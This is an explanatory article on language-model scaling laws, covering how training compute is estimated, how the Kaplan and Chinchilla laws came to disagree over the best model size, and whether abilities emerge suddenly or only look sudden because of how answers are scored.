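# Scaling laws and the prediction of AI capability from training compute: which variable should capability be plotted against?

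## What is a scaling law, and what does it predict?

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, such as the model's size, the quantity of data and, above all, the amount of computation. Developers train a series of small models, measure each one, fit a curve to the results and extend it to decide how to spend the budget of a much larger run. Forecasters extend the same curves more loosely, to predict what future models will be able to do. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, is the best-known early example. The researchers trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that error fell along smooth curves as size, data and computation grew.

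A forecast of this kind needs a variable on the horizontal axis. The usual one is raw training compute, a count of arithmetic operations. A forecaster can also adjust that count for how efficiently the developer used the compute, multiply it by a factor for better algorithms ("effective compute"), or add the computation used in later training and in answering questions. Another option is to plot capability against release date. These choices give different curves for the same models, and therefore different forecasts.

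### Parameters, tokens, loss and FLOP

A language model is a large formula that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are short words or fragments of words. The formula's adjustable numbers are called parameters. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts every parameter to make that token slightly more probable. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens used in training.

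The loss is the average error of these predictions over a large sample of text, so lower is better. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.30.

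A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP in a training run, with no adjustment for how efficiently the training method uses them. The numbers are so large that people compare models' training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

There is a simple estimate of C that needs only N and D. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives it from the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the work. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the result joins a running sum. That is two operations per parameter per token, or 2N per token. The backward pass then works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly, and for every matrix it needs two further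 multiplications of the same size. One gives the effect of the matrix's own parameters on the loss. The other gives the effect of the matrix's inputs, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. So the backward pass costs about 4N per token, the two passes together cost 6N, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6ND

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

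The 6ND rule is accurate enough for most purposes. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, counted the operations in detail for six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The estimates differ more for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. 6ND gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations, Gopher's developers put the figure at 5.76 × 10^23, and the Chinchilla paper's own count was 6.3 × 10^23. The highest figure is about a quarter above the lowest, which is a tenth of an order of magnitude and small on curves that span many orders.

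The 6ND rule has known exceptions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, says the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass in most layers, but the same amount in the first layer and three times as much in other layers when training handles very few examples at once. The rule also omits part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others in the passage. The compute this part needs per token grows with the length of the passage. How To Scale Your Model finds that, for a network about 8,000 numbers wide, this part uses more compute than the rest of the network only in passages of more than about 64,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many parallel blocks, so N must count only the parameters that a token passes through. These can be a small fraction of the total, and using the total in 6ND overstates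 the compute, perhaps badly.

### Why a power law is a straight line

Most scaling laws are power laws, relations of the form y = a·x^b. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope b, so the graphs nearly always have logarithmic axes. Each step to the right on such a graph multiplies x by ten and y by a constant factor.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that, when a developer uses compute efficiently, loss L is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of about 11%. Another factor of ten takes off 11% of what remains, for a total drop of about 21%. The improvement is very regular, but halving the loss at this rate takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase.

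A scaling law may not hold beyond the range of the data it was fitted to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data, but they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

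### The general formula

It must flatten because text is partly unpredictable. A reader who knows everything about English still cannot say which surname comes next in a stranger's address book. Hoffmann and colleagues put this into a formula that has become the standard one:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale. A/N^α is the loss added because the model has only N parameters, which limit how well it can predict text even with perfect training. B/D^β is the loss added because the model was trained on only D tokens. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from the results of more than 400 training runs.

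*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay on the practice of training large models, compares the two penalties to the limits of a telescope. Parameters are like the width of the aperture, and tokens are like the length of the exposure. Increasing either one brings out finer detail, and both draw on the same budget.

The fitted formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94, for Chinchilla and 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99, for Gopher. Gopher has four times as many parameters, so its size penalty is smaller, but it was trained on so few tokens that its larger data penalty outweighs this advantage. The two models used nearly the same amount of compute, so a graph of loss against C would show Gopher above Chinchilla at almost the same point on the horizontal axis.

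The floor also changes what an exponent means. Kaplan and colleagues' law has no floor, so the 11% drop applies to the whole loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, only the part above 1.69 shrinks. Ten times the compute, divided optimally between parameters and tokens, cuts that part by about 30%, but cuts the total loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 4%. To see a straight line on logarithmic axes, one has to subtract E first. E is an estimate, and a wrong value bends the line.

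Compute-optimal training means choosing N and D so as to get the lowest loss from a given C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Since C ≈ 6ND, fixing C and choosing N also fixes D, at C/6N. A larger N then shrinks the size penalty and swells the data penalty, and the best N is the point where a further small change would gain as much on one as it lost on the other. Solving for that point gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and a best ratio of tokens to parameters that grows as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the second exponent is close to zero and the ratio hardly moves. Chinchilla's own ratio, 1.4 trillion tokens to 70 billion parameters, is 20 to 1, and that has become a common rule of thumb. (Kaplan and colleagues had earlier arrived at a very different split, with most of any extra compute going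 into size.)

Many developers deliberately over-train, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal, usually because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. According to the formula, a model with half the optimal number of parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about 2.4 times as many tokens, which takes about 20% more compute. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs nearly three times the optimal compute. The extra compute may be well worth it to the developer, but a forecaster who judges the model by its training compute can overestimate how good it is.

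The formula was meant for dividing up a compute budget, and it seems to do that better than it predicts the loss of much larger runs. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested it on runs that used more compute than the runs it was fitted to, and its shortcomings grew as the gap in compute widened.

### Two kinds of curve

People use the phrase "scaling law" for two kinds of graph that look alike and mean different things.

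A controlled curve comes from a series of runs in which one team keeps the method the same and varies only the scale. The formula above describes a curve of this kind. If the larger model has a lower loss, the extra scale is the reason, because little else changed. However, the result applies only to that method. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that each model family (models of different sizes that one developer trained with nearly the same method) has its own slope and starting height. They add that public families usually contain only three to five sizes, which gives very few points for fitting a line.

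An observational curve is fitted to finished models from many developers, so it needs no new training runs and covers the models people care about. But larger models also tend to be newer, and newer models tend to have better data and algorithms, so the slope mixes the effect of compute with everything else that changed. Some of today's small models outperform much larger ones from a few years ago. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* attributes most of this improvement to training text that is closer to the skills people want and, it adds cynically, to the tests. If that is right, two models trained with equal compute in different years can differ greatly in capability.

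The controlled curve estimates how much ten times the compute would improve a given method, while the observational curve estimates how good models with ten times the compute are, given the other changes that usually accompany more compute. A forecaster may want either estimate, but using the slope of one curve to make the other estimate is a mistake.

The vertical axes usually differ too. Loss works well within a controlled series of models, but it can't be compared directly across models with different tokenizers or training data. Kaplan and colleagues warned that some of the constants in their fits depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared pairs of models trained with the same N and D on different datasets, using six datasets that ranged from web pages to program code. The losses in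 a pair differed, but a shifted power law converted one into the other, and the conversion still held for models with twenty times the compute of those used to fit it. So a law for one dataset can help predict loss on another, but only after someone has trained a few models on both, and a forecaster looking at rival companies' products has no such pairs.

Observational curves mostly use downstream scores, which are a model's results on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). Some combine many benchmarks into a latent capability score, one number per model. Ruan and colleagues calculated such a score for 77 models in 21 families, and it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between them. A more recent measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The classical laws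 describe loss rather than any of these measures, and ability can't be safely inferred from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance on individual tasks can improve, level off or even get worse while loss declines smoothly.

### Where the compute goes now

In 2020 and 2022, the meaning of "the compute of a model" was fairly clear because nearly all of it went into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Compute now has two additional uses.

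Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempts more likely. Compute is harder to account for than in pretraining. Generating an attempt takes forward passes, at about 2N operations per token, and a run may produce a great deal of text from which the model learns little. There is also no fixed body of text on which to measure a loss.

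Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses to answer. It takes about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, or 1.4 × 10^11 for a model of Chinchilla's size. Training takes 6N per token, so such a model would have to generate three times as many tokens as it was trained on, about 4.2 trillion, before its inference compute equaled its training compute. The operator can choose how much compute to use for each answer. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, and agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools, write far more. This extra compute can improve the results of the same model without changing its training compute.

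This last stage seems to be growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of the institute's work on the subject, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures measure capacity rather than actual use.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* traces how the word "scaling", first used for parameters, came to cover data, then reinforcement learning and computation at the time of answering. It argues that clear laws exist only for the relationship between model size, the amount of text from a fixed source, and loss on that same kind of text. The broader claim that more of these inputs helps may well be true, but it has no agreed exponent.

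### What a forecaster needs from the horizontal axis

Four properties would make a variable a good one to plot capability against. No candidate obviously has all of them.

The variable should be measurable before training or soon after it. Compute meets this requirement for developers, who, as Hoffmann and colleagues observe, often know their budget in advance from the number of chips they have and how long they can use them. Outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains how to do this from the architecture, by counting the operations in a forward pass and adding those in the backward pass, but the method needs details that companies often don't publish. Ruan and colleagues, for instance, had no public compute figure for GPT-4 and could place it only by its test results.

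A given value of the variable should also mean the same thing for different models. With raw compute it doesn't if some models are over-trained. One way to correct for this is to use scaled compute, the amount that compute-optimal training would have needed to reach the same loss. In the example of the model at a quarter of the optimal size, the correction would divide raw compute by nearly three. But it doesn't account for better data or algorithms, and Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ a good deal in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

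The variable that capability is plotted against should also be a cause of capability, so that increasing it increases capability. A variable can predict well without being a cause. Release date does so only because it tracks what developers changed over time. A latent capability score predicts other test results, but it is itself a result, and developers can't increase it directly. Such proxies work only while the factors behind them keep changing together. If chips ran short and training budgets stopped growing, a forecast based on release date would be wrong without warning. For compute, controlled experiments are good evidence of a causal role, because the experimenters changed the scale and little else. But compute is one cause among several, and more of it helps only if the data contains more to learn, the network can represent it, and training stays stable at the larger size.

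Finally, the variable's own future should be forecastable. Predicting capability in 2030 from a curve of capability against compute requires an estimate of the compute used in 2030. In Epoch AI's records, training compute has grown by about 4.2 times a year, with a range of 3.7 to 4.6, which means a factor of ten roughly every 19 months. Five more years at those rates would multiply it by between 700 and 2,100. The ends of that range differ by less than half an order of magnitude, which is small by the standards of this field, but the range only describes how well the past trend fits and does not include the chance that growth slows down. Release date needs no such forecast, which is a large part of its appeal.

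## Why did two studies that counted compute differently reach different laws?

Two influential studies counted training compute differently and disagreed about how model size should grow with the compute budget C. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size grows as about C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found about C^0.50. Compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the exponents for N and D must sum to about 1. The exponents for training tokens are therefore about 0.27 and 0.50, respectively.

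With 1,000 times more compute, the first law gives a model about 155 times larger, trained on only 6.5 times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter falls by a factor of 24. The second law increases both model size and tokens by a factor of about 32, so the number of tokens per parameter stays the same.

Developers mostly followed the first law. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Gopher had 1.1 tokens per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, had 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues put the best ratio of tokens to parameters near 20. If they were right, a curve of capability against compute fitted to such models would understate what the same compute could achieve.

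### How Kaplan and colleagues measured compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained nearly all their models on the same schedule of 250,000 steps. At each step, the model processed a batch of 524,288 tokens before the algorithm adjusted its parameters, for a total of about 131 billion tokens per run. The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, rose over the first 3,000 steps (the warm-up) and then fell gradually to zero. To find out how a model would do with less compute, the researchers read its loss partway through the run instead of training it again on a shorter schedule.

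They used two compute variables. One was C, the compute the run actually used. The other was C_min, an estimate of the least compute that would have reached the same loss with much smaller batches. The reason for the second variable is that very large batches waste compute. Beyond a "critical" batch size, more text per step does little to improve each adjustment. This critical size depends on how good the model already is, and the researchers fitted a formula to it:

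C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit), where B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens

When the loss L is 5, the critical batch size is about 94,000 tokens. The fixed batch size B was more than five times that, so C_min is only about 15% of C. When L is 3, the critical batch size is about 1.1 million tokens and C_min is about 67% of C. The correction therefore moves the weakest models far to the left on the graph and the strongest ones only a little, which makes the line less steep.

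In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out that the exponent was 0.88 for C and 0.73 for C_min. For 1,000 times more compute, the first exponent gives a model about 437 times larger, and the second gives the 155 mentioned above. Kaplan and colleagues recommended C_min for predictions, so 0.73 became the famous number.

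Their advice to spend mostly on size comes from an equation in which the penalty for a short run is inversely proportional to the number of steps raised to the power 0.76. The penalty falls so quickly that a moderate amount of training removes most of it, and further compute does more good as extra parameters. On this account, a developer should stop training when the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that their exponent for data (0.095) is larger than their exponent for parameters (0.076), which seems to favor data. But the 0.095 comes from a different equation, which describes models that train on a limited dataset until they stop improving.

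Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their laws would eventually contradict each other. If data grew as slowly as they proposed, their compute curve would at some point predict a lower loss than was possible under their data curve. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^24 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher and Chinchilla each used a little more than half that amount.

### Three methods that gave about 0.50

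Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million. Hoffmann's team also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, so that the rate had come down by the end of training. They estimated the best model size in three ways.

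The first method used whole training curves. The researchers trained models of each size on four schedules of different lengths and plotted loss against compute for every run. At each of 1,500 compute values, they recorded the model size of the run with the lowest loss. A power law fitted to those sizes as a function of compute had an exponent of 0.50.

In the second method, called IsoFLOP, the researchers set nine compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens so that every run used the same compute. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest had seen too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget, took its lowest point as the best size, and got an exponent of 0.49. Repeating this on web text and on program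 code gave 0.50 and 0.53.

The third method fitted the general formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the final losses of all the runs and calculated the best model size from the coefficients. This gave an exponent of 0.46.

Two head-to-head tests supported the lower exponents. At 10^21 FLOP, the optimal model size was 4.68 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' law and 2.86 billion under Hoffmann and colleagues' first method. The DeepMind researchers trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. The gap between the estimates widens quickly with compute. At Gopher's budget, which was 576 times larger, Kaplan's law gives about 480 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives about 69 billion.

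The second test was Chinchilla itself, a model a quarter of Gopher's size. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 54.4%. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), which lowers the loss by itself, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The results are strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but much weaker evidence for an exponent of exactly 0.50, because two large runs can't determine a slope and a somewhat higher exponent would also fit these results.

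For two years, the main published explanation for the earlier study's error came from Hoffmann and colleagues, and it turned out to be mostly wrong. When Kaplan and colleagues read a loss partway through a long run, the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than a properly scheduled short run would have reached. This made short training look worse than it was, and Hoffmann and colleagues argued that it contributed to the wrong exponent.

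### Counting the vocabulary

A language model first looks up each token in a table that holds a list of numbers, called embedding parameters, for every entry in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left these parameters out of N, and therefore out of both C and C_min. They did this because performance seemed to depend on the number of layers as well as on size when they counted the embeddings, but models of different depths fell on a single curve when they excluded them.

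The exclusion matters a great deal for a small model but hardly at all for a large one. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so the table has 50,257 × width parameters, where width is the length of each list. The rest of the network has about 12 × layers × width² parameters.

| Width | Layers | Embedding parameters | Other parameters | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
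| 128 | 4 | 6.4 million | 0.8 million | 89% |
| 768 | 12 | 38.6 million | 84.9 million | 31% |
| 12,288 | 96 | 0.6 billion | 173.9 billion | 0.4% |

The last row is about the size of GPT-3. From the first row to the last, the number of parameters grows about 24,000-fold if embeddings are counted, but about 221,000-fold if they are left out.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, showed that this could account for most of the disagreement. A simplified version of their argument assumes that Hoffmann and colleagues are right, so the best number of tokens grows in proportion to total parameters. When a designer makes a model wider and deeper together, the embedding table grows in proportion to the width, while the rest of the network, n, grows roughly as the width cubed. In a tiny model the table is nearly the whole model, so total parameters grow only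 as n^(1/3), and so do the tokens. Non-embedding compute is 6 × n × tokens, so it grows as n^(4/3), which means n grows as compute^(3/4). This exponent of 0.75 is close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, even though the assumed law has an exponent of 0.50 when all parameters are counted.

In a real series of models, the exponent changes with size, so the relationship isn't a power law. Pearce and Song's formula gives an exponent of about 0.76 for the smallest models, about 0.85 near ten million non-embedding parameters, and about 0.51 for very large models. A researcher who has only small models sees a short piece of this curve, which can easily look like a straight line.

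They checked the argument in two ways. First, they used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 models of the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, and counted parameters and compute without embeddings. The fitted exponent was 0.74 with the original coefficients and 0.78 with a corrected set. Then they trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. This directly shows that the choice of variable can change the law, although the models were extremely small.

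The same problem affects the relationship between compute and loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as C^−0.057. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that the part of the loss above the floor falls as about C^−0.155, or C^−0.178 with the corrected coefficients. When Pearce and Song fitted their artificial small-model data with embeddings left out and no floor, they got exponents of −0.066 and −0.069. They recommend counting all parameters and all compute, and including a floor in the fit.

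### Warm-up and tuning

Porian and colleagues investigated the same disagreement with more than 900 training runs, using models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and compute budgets similar to those of Kaplan and colleagues. They began by closely imitating the 2020 method and then corrected one thing at a time, on two collections of web text. The table gives the exponent for model size after each change.

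| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Last layer included in the compute count | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, constant learning rate | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The first correction is to count the compute used by the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Unlike the lookup at the start, this takes real computation. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10% for the largest models and about 90% for the smallest.

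The second reason is the warm-up, which lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size. For many small models, this was at least as long as the best training run for their compute budget, so those models had to train on more text than they needed to finish it. This raised the best number of tokens at small compute budgets, so that number seemed to grow slowly with compute and the best model size seemed to grow fast. Porian and colleagues replaced the fixed warm-up with one that lasted as many tokens as the model had parameters.

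Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only about 0.03, though Hoffmann and colleagues had thought the matching essential. Decay lowers the loss, and more so in larger runs, but it has little effect on which model size is best.

The last correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and a setting that controls how the optimizer averages recent adjustments. With batches of half a million tokens, the best small models had trained for only a few hundred steps. Tuning brought the exponent to about 0.50 without learning-rate decay. On RefinedWeb, the best ratio of tokens to parameters had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the imitation of the 2020 method. After tuning, it stayed between 14 and 16. When extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, the new law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's.

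In both explanations, the largest single cause is the compute count, not learning-rate decay. Both corrections to the count add the same number of parameters for Kaplan and colleagues' models, because one table served as both the embedding and the last layer. Pearce and Song include the table because they think it stores useful knowledge about language, while Porian and colleagues include it because multiplying by it takes computation.

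Pearce and Song disagree with Porian and colleagues about how much the count leaves unexplained. Pearce and Song lower the exponent from 0.73 to about 0.50 by changing the count alone. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, changing the count removes between 38% and 48% of the total change, and the warm-up and tuning account for most of the rest. Part of the disagreement comes from the starting point, since Pearce and Song's 0.73 already includes a correction for batch size and Porian and colleagues' 0.88 does not. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old count and warm-up, they got 0.717, very near the published 0.73. But the warm-up is a real difference that Pearce and Song didn't identify. Their artificial data could not have revealed it, because it came from a formula fitted to models with suitable schedules.

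Porian and colleagues have better evidence about what went wrong in 2020, because their experiments used about 1,000 times more compute than Pearce and Song's, and they reproduced the original result before correcting it. But the table is not an exact breakdown of the causes, because the size of each step probably depends on the order of the corrections. With a different order, the warm-up could account for more of the difference.

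All of these errors shrink as models grow. The last layer becomes a negligible part of the total, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and tuning matters less. The errors would hardly affect a law fitted only to large models. But scaling laws are meant to predict large runs from small ones, and the definition of compute matters most for small runs.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

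Hoffmann and colleagues' third method gave an exponent of 0.46, a little below the other two methods' exponents, with a reported range of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Chinchilla Scaling* that such a narrow range would require more than 600,000 training runs, but the DeepMind team had probably carried out fewer than 500. They reconstructed the data from the published graphs and refitted the formula. They concluded that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and that the published coefficients were rounded heavily enough to bias the predictions.

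Pearce and Song give both sets of coefficients with more decimal places:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.46 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.51 |

Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the penalty for Chinchilla's limited data from 0.14 to 0.16. The formula predicts a difference in loss of only about 0.05 between Chinchilla and Gopher, so an error of 0.02 matters.

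The correction matters more for the best model size. At Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, the original coefficients give about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The corrected coefficients give about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter, which is close to how DeepMind trained Chinchilla. The well-known rule of 20 tokens per parameter came from the first two methods, and it agrees with the corrected formula but not with the published one.

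The new coefficients also raise the irreducible loss from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement from further scaling. Ten times the compute would remove about 34% of the remaining reducible loss, slightly more than under the original fit, but it would lower the total loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 3%, compared with about 4% before. Because the two fits share much of their data but give different values for the irreducible loss, a forecaster should be wary of any argument that depends on its exact value.

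### Estimates since 2025

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice to increase parameters and tokens together still held. This supports the method, but because the paper tested only the original study's analysis, it can't show that the same ratio is best for other data or newer kinds of model.

The details of the fit are less certain. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in the formula, the training setup and the fitting procedure may lead to significantly different conclusions. It also found that many papers leave out details needed to repeat the work, and concluded that no known procedure guarantees a good fit. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases in the parabola fits of Hoffmann and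 colleagues' second method.

The choice of runs is one source of trouble. If every model in a series has the same ratio of tokens to parameters, N and D rise together, and it is hard to tell from the data which of them lowered the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted several formulas to such runs and used them to predict the loss at other ratios. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 78% of the variation on average, and Kaplan and colleagues' explained 50%. In 183 of 900 fits of Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the fitting program barely moved two of the four constants from their starting values. A researcher who looked only at the finished curve could easily miss this failure, which resembles one that Besiroglu and colleagues had found two years earlier.

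Kaplan and colleagues' older formula may still be useful. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the penalties for limited size and limited data are added together, so more text helps a small model as much as a large one. Kaplan and colleagues combined the two inside a single power, so the benefit of each depends on the other. *Skaling* (2026) tested a hybrid that takes its exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and this coupling from the older one. On a set of training results called Farseer, the hybrid had about half the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula within the fitted range and about a third of the error for larger models. The two were about equal in the test furthest from the fitted range, so the better fit did not much improve long-range prediction.

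Mixture-of-experts models also raise the question of what to count. The parameters a token skips add little to the compute per token but can still improve predictions, so an exponent for "model size" could change a great deal depending on whether it counts all parameters or only the active ones. Clark and colleagues found in 2022 that adding experts helps less as models get larger. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this analysis had kept the number of training tokens fixed, as Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020, and so may have underestimated the benefit.

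## Do abilities rise smoothly with compute, or do they jump?

Loss falls smoothly as training compute grows by many orders of magnitude, but most people want to know whether a model can do particular tasks, such as adding two numbers or passing an exam. Scores on such tasks have often seemed to rise much less smoothly. In the early 2020s, several families of language models seemed to do no better than guessing at some tasks until they reached a certain amount of compute, and then did them well. If abilities really appear like this, forecasters can't predict them by extrapolating the scores of models trained with less compute, however carefully they measure compute.

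### The evidence for jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The paper plots performance against raw training compute. The table gives some of its examples, with the scale at which each ability appeared.

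| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better with written-out working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Math word problems, helped by written-out reasoning | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
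| MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context, a test of word meanings | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last row is the most worrying for a forecaster because it shows that scores that stay flat at first can still rise with more compute. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models scored at chance on Word in Context, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Then Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, scored well above chance with about five times Chinchilla's compute.

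The thresholds vary between models, though. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more parameters and more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggested better data and architecture as possible reasons. The models on the graphs are also far apart in compute. GPT-3's two largest versions differ about 13-fold, so an apparent jump between them could be a gradual rise across that range.

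### How scoring whole answers creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models had probably improved smoothly and that the scoring rules made the improvement look sudden. Their mathematical model starts from the loss on a single token, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token. If that loss falls along a power law, p rises smoothly toward 1. But many tests give credit only when every token is correct. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is p^L.

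Suppose an answer needs 20 correct tokens. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets the whole answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.70^20 ≈ 0.0008). At 0.90 it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 0.99 it succeeds 82% of the time. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 6 to 2 to 0.2. A researcher who counts wrong tokens sees progress at every stage, while one who counts perfect answers sees a small gain and then a large jump, even though the last increase in per-token accuracy is less than half the size of the one before it.

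Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that real errors are not independent, but the simple formula produces curves much like the published ones. They tested it on four GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, exact accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance (the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer), the improvement was smooth.

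Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of discontinuity. A model gets full credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability, so a rise in that probability from 0.24 to 0.26 can change the score from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most five of the 39 metrics used on BIG-bench. In a hand-labeled list of emergent abilities, multiple-choice grading and exact matching accounted for more than 92% of the cases. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored LaMDA's public outputs with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities, instead of multiple-choice grades, the jumps disappeared.

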